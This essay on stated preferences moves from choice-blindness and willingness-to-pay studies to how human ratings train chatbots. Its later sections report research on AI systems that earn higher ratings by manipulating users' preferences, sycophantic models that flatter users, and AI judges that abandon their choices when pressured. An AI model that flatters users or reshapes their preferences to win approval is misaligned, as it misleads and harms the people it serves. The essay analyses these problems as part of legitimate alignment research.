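The shoppers could tell the jams apart. On average they rated the difference as easy to taste, at 7.3 out of 10, and those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who got what they chose. Boredom doesn't seem to explain the missed swaps either. Half of the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they picked, and they were no better than the others at detecting jam swaps and worse at detecting tea swaps.

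Hall and colleagues conclude that if people accept the opposite of what they chose, a choice can't simply reveal an underlying preference. I think this goes further than the evidence supports. To catch the swap, a shopper has to compare the jam she is tasting with her memory of one she tasted a minute ago, and then suspect a friendly stranger of deceiving her. She can fail to do this and still have had a good reason for her first choice. Similarly, someone who is served the wrong curry may eat it quite happily even if he had a reason for ordering the other one.

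Some details of the experiments also suggest that the first choices had a basis. A few of Johansson and colleagues' participants described the face they had really chosen. One said she liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Shoppers were more likely to notice a swap between two jams if they had rated them further apart, though this wasn't true of tea. A direct test would be to bring the shoppers back a week later and repeatedly offer them the same two unlabelled jams, without swapping them. If a woman kept choosing blackcurrant over blueberry, she would have a preference, whether or not she had noticed the original swap. But each shopper chose a jam only once.

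The studies cast more doubt on the reasons people give for their preferences. If people can fluently and confidently explain why they chose something they in fact turned down, their explanations of why they like coffee or opera deserve less trust too. Burke thought that a smoker knows habit alone reconciled him to tobacco, but these experiments give us reason to doubt that the smoker could be sure.

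### What people say they would pay

Someone with a sound preference may still exaggerate it. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*. Its size varies a lot between studies. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues compared 83 pairs of hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 1.35, but the average was about 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps.

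A later analysis of 77 studies of consumer goods, published in 2020 by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt, estimated that people overstate what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. At that rate, people who say they would pay £12.10 for a bag of coffee would actually pay about £10. The gap was larger for expensive products, and larger when researchers inferred what people would pay from their choices between priced options than when they asked for a figure directly. This surprised many market researchers, who had assumed that the indirect method would be more accurate.

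A manufacturer can divide the average answer by 1.21 and probably get close to what people will pay on average. This won't correct an individual's answer, because some people exaggerate far more than others. An exaggerated answer can also be a sincere report of a wrong prediction. A man who expects to pay £12 but balks at the till has mispredicted his own behaviour, much like the students who underpriced their mugs.

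The bias matters most for things nobody sells. If an oil spill kills wildlife, a court may want to know what the loss was worth to the public, including people who will never visit the coast. Economists often estimate this by asking people directly, a method called *contingent valuation*. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to cover oil ponds with nets, so that migrating birds wouldn't land in them and drown. They told some people that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

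Taken literally, these answers mean that a bird is worth four cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. More likely, people were saying how much they wanted to do something for birds, and had to say it in dollars. That attitude would be sincere, but a court can't measure a spill's damage with a figure that barely changes when the benefit grows a hundredfold. The survey may have hidden some of the effect, because it also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and the three shares ranged only from "much less than 1 per cent" to about 2 per cent. Someone who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have thought that all three losses were small.

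In 2012 two economists argued in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* about whether such surveys can be repaired. Jerry Hausman of MIT (not the Hausman who wrote with McPherson) thought they couldn't. He objected to hypothetical bias, insensitivity to quantity and the endowment effect, which also showed up with the mugs. He thought the amounts people offer must add up, as well as rise with the size of the benefit. Suppose one group would pay £40 to clean two lakes, a second would pay £35 to clean the first lake, and a third would pay £30 to clean the second once the first was clean. The same two lakes are then worth either £40 or £65. Hausman concluded that having no number was better than having one from such a survey, and that experts and elected officials should decide instead.

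Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's survey after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, replied that bad results come mostly from bad surveys. In a good survey, people learn exactly what the programme would do, vote for or against it at a stated cost in tax, and believe that the result might influence the government. They then have a reason to answer honestly, because they might have to pay. A review he had led in the 1990s also supported his case. It covered 83 studies and compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. On average, the survey values were about 0.89 times those inferred from behaviour.

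Carson's case is stronger for fishing trips and other things that people know from experience. Hausman's doubts are harder to answer for birds that respondents will never see. No one has travelled or bought anything because of these birds, so there is no behaviour to compare with the survey answers. Better survey design can make people take the question more seriously, but it can't give them an opinion about 20,000 birds if they didn't already have one.

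### Four checks on an answer

Survey researchers have ways to tell which answers deserve more trust. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the people who rate AI outputs, list four signs of a genuine preference: the person gives the same answer later, gives it again when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, acts as the answer predicts, and has other attitudes that fit with it.

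These checks catch most of the failures above. Converse's random answerers would usually give different answers when asked again. The student with the two bets was consistent until asked to price them instead of choosing between them. A shopper who exaggerates what she would pay for coffee won't pay that much at the till. And if a man offers $80 to save birds but opposes every other measure to protect them, his offer is probably weak evidence that he values them.

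A real preference can also appear inconsistent if it depends on a person's state. People who had learned to like a caffeinated drink showed that liking clearly only when they were short of caffeine, so they might rate it highly before breakfast but not at eleven. A researcher who asked them twice without recording when they last had caffeine might wrongly conclude that they had no preference.

A man who has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for thirty years and has no wish to stop can pass all four checks, and more convincingly than most people would on almost any question about politics or their taste in jam. Such a man says in January that he would rather smoke than not, and he says so again in June. He gives the same answer whether the question is about "carrying on smoking" or "not giving up". He buys a packet every day, as he said he would. He resents tobacco taxes, likes pubs with a covered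 yard and finds non-smoking hotels a nuisance.

The checks favour habits that are hard to break, as Brandt's test did, so the smoker's dependence helps him pass. Withdrawal brings back the same want every morning, which keeps his answers consistent and makes his purchases easy to predict. He has also had thirty years to arrange his opinions and habits around smoking.

A smoker who wishes he could quit is a slightly harder case, because his wish conflicts with his smoking and might count against him on the fourth check. But he will probably pass too if the question is only whether he would like a cigarette now.

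Ghafouri and colleagues write that answers which pass such tests probably capture something meaningful about what people value. That is fair if "what people value" means what they care about, but it doesn't follow that what they care about is good for them. A dependent smoker would be about as likely to pass the checks whether or not smoking did him any good, so, as with the habit-forming drinks, his passing is little evidence that it does. Someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what you prefer will give the result more weight. But most defenders of that view count only informed preferences, and none of the four checks tests whether the smoker knows what cigarettes do to him.

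Economists often prefer to look at what people buy, because people can say they would pay for something without having to do so. Real payments remove hypothetical bias, but preferences can still depend on the question. Eleven of the fourteen students who played for real winnings still contradicted themselves. Payments are also no better than survey answers as evidence of whether a thing is good for the buyer. The regular drug user in the opponent-process example would pay more for a dose than the novice and still feel worse than the novice did. To find out whether smoking is good for the man with the daily packet, a researcher would need evidence other than his choices, such as the state of his lungs or how he feels some months after giving up.

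## Ratings used to train AI systems

Companies that build chatbots rely heavily on stated preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot to give the sort of answer people pick. If the raters are guessing, or would pick differently next week, the chatbot still learns from their choices. A chatbot can also change what its users like, which a consumer survey rarely does.

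### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Training from *human feedback*, meaning people's ratings or comparisons of AI outputs, usually has three steps. First, raters read a question with two answers and choose the better one. Second, engineers build a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score, and adjust it until its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. This model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. Third, the engineers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

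Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

chance that a rater picks A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.1, e^−1.1 is about 0.33, and the chance that a rater picks A is 1 ÷ 1.33, or 75 per cent.

Engineers infer the scores from raters' choices by minimizing a total penalty. Each choice adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. With these scores, a choice of A adds 0.29 and a choice of B adds 1.39. If 75 out of 100 raters pick A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's.

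Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would fit just as well. The reward model can learn that A is better than B without learning whether either answer is good.

The formula also doesn't distinguish a weak preference from guesswork, and neither does a single set of survey answers. The difference in scores is 1.1 whether all 100 raters would pick A three times in four, or 50 firmly prefer A and the other 50 toss a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference is worth learning from, but object that a coin toss gives engineers no information about anyone's values.

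### Do raters have preferences about the answers?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of guessing in two public collections of ratings. In one, PRISM, some people had scored the same reply to the same message more than once. One rater scored a friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100.

In the other collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided that the requests in each pair meant the same.

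The team then tested whether inconsistent raters affect which requests are judged harmful. They ranked the PluriHarms raters by consistency and kept the more consistent half. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view on whether it was harmful. Dropping the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. The consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters' errors didn't simply cancel out.

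But the team's measure of inconsistency is open to question. For this test, they compared how widely each person's scores spread within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread in random sets of that person's scores, rather than using repeated questions. By this measure, someone who gives 95 to every request about self-harm counts as more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions, though the second rater may be reading more carefully. The measure could also explain part of the 13-point gap, because people who give everything in a theme a high score will look consistent.

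Some labels will also flip by chance when only five people vote. Ghafouri and colleagues counted 17 flipped requests when they kept the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they kept the less consistent half. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the swap from the jam and tea experiments with people doing this kind of rating. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. Immediately after four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. The workers missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

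One rater chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

However, in about 35 per cent of the swaps, raters reported nothing odd but gave an explanation that described the answer they had originally chosen. Only 21 per cent of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to match to either answer. So raters often kept some memory of their original choice. Wu used AI systems to sort the explanations and then checked the results by hand.

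The bigger limit is that missing a swap doesn't put a wrong label into the training data, because companies train on the rater's original click and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. As with the jam, a rater who misses a swap may still have had a good reason for the first choice. Many professional rating platforms also keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Wu leaves to future work whether raters make the same choices when asked again.

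Another of Wu's figures may be more worrying for training. The 50 raters agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, but much of it could be guesswork.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using a standard collection of about 160,000 comparisons. Wu reversed a random share of the labels, trained reward models on the data, and tested them on other comparisons whose labels had not been changed. The main measure was the *margin*, the average difference between the model's scores for the answer raters chose and the one they rejected. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved the margin for a small model, and reversing about 33 per cent halved it for a larger one.

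Engineers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it gives the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. This accuracy showed little of the damage from reversed labels. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent reversed.

Both can happen under the formula. If the difference between A's and B's scores shrinks from 1.1 to 0.55, the chance of picking A falls from 75 to about 63 per cent, but A still has the higher score. A smaller margin is also a sensible response to noisier labels, so it needn't mean the reward model has become much worse at choosing.

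Wu tested the reward models trained on partly reversed labels by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the answer each model rated highest. A reward model trained without reversed labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels Wu had reversed, the smaller the improvement over a random pick. At 50 per cent there was no improvement, which was inevitable because reversing half the labels at random leaves no information in them. The results at lower percentages are more useful, though the scores came from a reward model and not a person.

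Defenders of the method can reply that people rate clear differences in quality reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this probably holds for many rating tasks. Raters don't need settled values to prefer a correct sum to a wrong one, for example. The doubts are strongest for questions about harm, politics or emotional support, where raters may have to make up their minds on the spot.

But close calls may matter more than this reply suggests. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in two other ways. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is slightly surprising, since one might expect a wrong label on an obvious case to do more harm. The result comes from two fairly small models and one collection of ratings. If it holds for larger models, reward models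 depend heavily on the comparisons where raters are least sure.

### A month with a friendlier AI

A rater usually judges an answer once, whereas a chatbot's users may come back every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to ratings when people use a chatbot daily.

The team recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations or subtracting it. Adding the pattern made the AI "relationship-seeking". It joked, claimed to have feelings and a life history, and acted as if it cared about the user. Subtracting it made the AI cold and formal. The team randomised which version people used, whether they talked about their own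 lives or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the cold ones more. A company that tested both on a single day would overestimate how much more its regular users would enjoy the relationship-seeking one.

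Helpfulness ratings showed no such change. On average, people rated the friendly and cold versions almost equally helpful throughout the month. So what a company asks people may matter as much as when it asks them.

*Separation distress* rose while the engagement advantage shrank. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Over the whole month, the rating was about 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster for the friendlier ones. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

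This looks like wanting that grows while liking falls, but sadness is an indirect measure of wanting. The participants couldn't choose to talk to the AI more often, so the trial didn't measure whether they would have. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the conversations and the paid work. Losing the pay might explain some of the general rise, but it can't explain the difference between the friendly and cold versions, because the pay was the same for both.

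Kirk and colleagues also drew a trend line for each person and found that 23.0 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who had the cold versions. It depends only on whether each line sloped up or down, so a tiny fall in liking counts as much as a large one.

The comparison between versions is more informative, because most of the 23.0 per cent who showed this pattern would presumably have shown it with a cold AI as well. The share was roughly 4 percentage points higher with a relationship-seeking version than with a cold one, or about one more person in every 23. The difference was about twice as large between people who discussed their own lives with a friendly AI and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

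The team also ran a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI in a single session. At the end of the month-long study, participants were about twice as likely as the single-session group to choose to say goodbye to the AI, and they expressed more interest in future AI companionship. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so these differences don't show that a month of conversations caused the attachment.

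The team also measured wellbeing directly, which gives evidence of value that doesn't depend on how people rate the AI. After a month, the questionnaires showed no detectable difference in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing between people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions and the rest. Those people had felt slightly more cheerful just after each conversation, but that benefit faded too. A month may be too short to reveal a slow benefit or harm. Still, these results give little support to the idea that the early 11-point advantage reflected something good for people in the long run.

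### When it pays to change the rater

In this trial, the researchers decided how friendly each version was, and none learned from the ratings. A system that learned from ratings over many sessions might get higher ratings by changing its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple mathematical model to show how.

In one example, a man called Bob can be in a "natural" or an "influenced" state. At each step, an AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he hates being exposed to them and rates it −100. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and in that influenced state he rates each further exposure +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural state.

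If doing nothing earns 0, influencing Bob once earns −100, twice earns 0, three times earns +100 and ten times earns +800. Influencing him therefore earns more than doing nothing over more than two steps. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, even though nobody told it to manipulate him.

One remedy is to use only the preferences Bob had at the beginning, but its effect depends on when engineers collected his ratings. If he was still in his natural state, the system would leave him alone. But if he had already become a conspiracy theorist, the system would lock in those preferences and draw him back if he lost interest. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he would give the same ratings if he were still under the influence of conspiracy theories.

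Locking in preferences can also block changes that people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose client at first endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot works only from those first ratings, it will encourage that thinking.

An AI assistant that follows a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant pushes him to become one, he turns into someone who dislikes the life. An assistant that follows his initial preference will keep encouraging him even though he is miserable.

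Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that engineers could set for a system whose users' preferences change. All eight have flaws:

| What the system aims for | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Good ratings at each moment | It pays to turn people into easier raters |
| A good rating at the end, looking back | Any influence is allowed if the person finally approves |
| What the person wanted at the start | Preferences get locked in |
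| What the person would have wanted without the system | It can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| Good ratings at each moment, without altering how preferences would have developed | The system may do almost nothing |
| A good rating right now, ignoring the future | Some bad influence works at once, and the system can do less |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
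| Only what every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

Many of these goals match positions in the older argument about acquired tastes. Choosing one set of preferences as correct is similar to asking what a fully informed version of someone would want. Letting every version of a person object is similar to refusing the billionaire's pill because your present self dislikes the new life.

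We also can't tell from ratings alone whether a system has corrupted someone's preferences or educated them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if you change the story and keep the numbers. Suppose that Bob hates his first evening at the opera and loves every one after that. The system would earn exactly the same ratings for taking him, but many people would be glad that it had.

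The researchers invented these examples and chose the payoffs, so the examples prove that each goal *can* go wrong, but not how often it does. They also assume that the system can plan several steps ahead. Many chatbots learn mostly from ratings of single exchanges, which leaves less scope for slowly changing someone's mind. But some kinds of influence work immediately. People click on clickbait before it disappoints them, and flattery can win a good rating in a single answer.

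### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model praised and agreed with users far too readily. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In training it had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and early tests with users had looked good. In this case ratings went up while the product, at least in OpenAI's view, got worse.

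In a 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. People who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to patch things up. But they rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again.

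Agreeing with a person who is right isn't flattery. But answers that agreed with the person got good ratings whether or not the person was right. Like a preference for the habit-forming drinks, a high rating is therefore poor evidence that an answer did anyone good.

Training can also exaggerate a mild taste for flattery. Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers, and 60 per cent pick the flattering one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flattery then adds about 0.4 points to an answer's score. A chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer will flatter in every such case, although 40 per cent of raters preferred the plain answer. In practice, engineers limit how far training can change a chatbot, so the effect should be weaker. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia that Wu cites, argues that training can amplify bias in raters' choices.

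Warmer models also seem to flatter more. When Kirk and colleagues ran their adjusted model through standard tests, its average score for flattery rose from 36.9 per cent in the coldest version to 88.6 per cent in the warmest. Those two versions were more extreme than any the participants talked to. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2025 that training five models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users sounded sad.

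These results make the month-long trial harder to interpret. If the relationship-seeking versions also agreed with people more, some of their early appeal may have come from flattery rather than friendliness.

Companies increasingly use AI systems as judges in place of people, but the problem remains. Wu asked AI judges to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the typical judge gave way about 91 per cent of the time. Changing your mind about a close call can be reasonable, and newer models may be firmer. But most of these judges reliably corrected Wu when Wu calmly misstated their choice, so losing track of it doesn't usually explain why they gave way.

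### Later ratings, and standards other than preference

In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed that people rate an AI system's advice only after learning what followed from it, because first impressions can mislead. A shopper might be pleased when an assistant tells her that a camera has the feature she wants, then disappointed when the camera arrives without it. Waiting for real consequences is slow, so in their method, *hindsight simulation*, an AI system generates a plausible outcome for the rater to consider first. In their tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, chatbots trained this way served people better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

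Delaying the rating works well when the harm affects the later rating. The camera buyer will notice what is missing, and the clickbait reader will stop trusting the site. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about systems that plan further ahead, since looking further ahead can reveal harms that an immediate rating misses.

However, the later a person gives a rating, the more time the system has had to change them. If Bob gives his only rating after a month of conspiracy theories, he will approve of the whole month. In the companion trial, people rated how engaging the friendly versions were more soberly after four weeks than they had at first. But a company that asked instead whether people wanted an AI companion in future would have found the friendly versions ahead, and using them had partly produced that preference. So a delayed question about whether the advice worked deserves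 more trust than one about whether the user wants more of it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose a more thorough change. They argue that preferences represent values poorly, and that the usual theory of rational choice does not address which preferences are acceptable. They think an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those for a good general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

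People already judge many professions by standards other than client satisfaction. A doctor who prescribes opioids to everyone who asks may get excellent ratings from her patients, but she is still a bad doctor by the standards of medicine. A patient's craving can be a medical reason for caution, whereas a reward model trained on her patients' ratings would score the prescription higher because of it.

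The proposal still relies partly on stated preferences, since people have to say which standards they accept. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that most people will agree that an AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy" without having thought about it, and that logically equivalent principles may get different levels of support depending on their wording. They suggest making people choose between conflicting principles. For example, someone who says that a chatbot should respect autonomy could be asked about Alice, who told it last month to refuse all her requests for unhealthy food and now asks it to order a burger. They would have to say whether the chatbot should help her.
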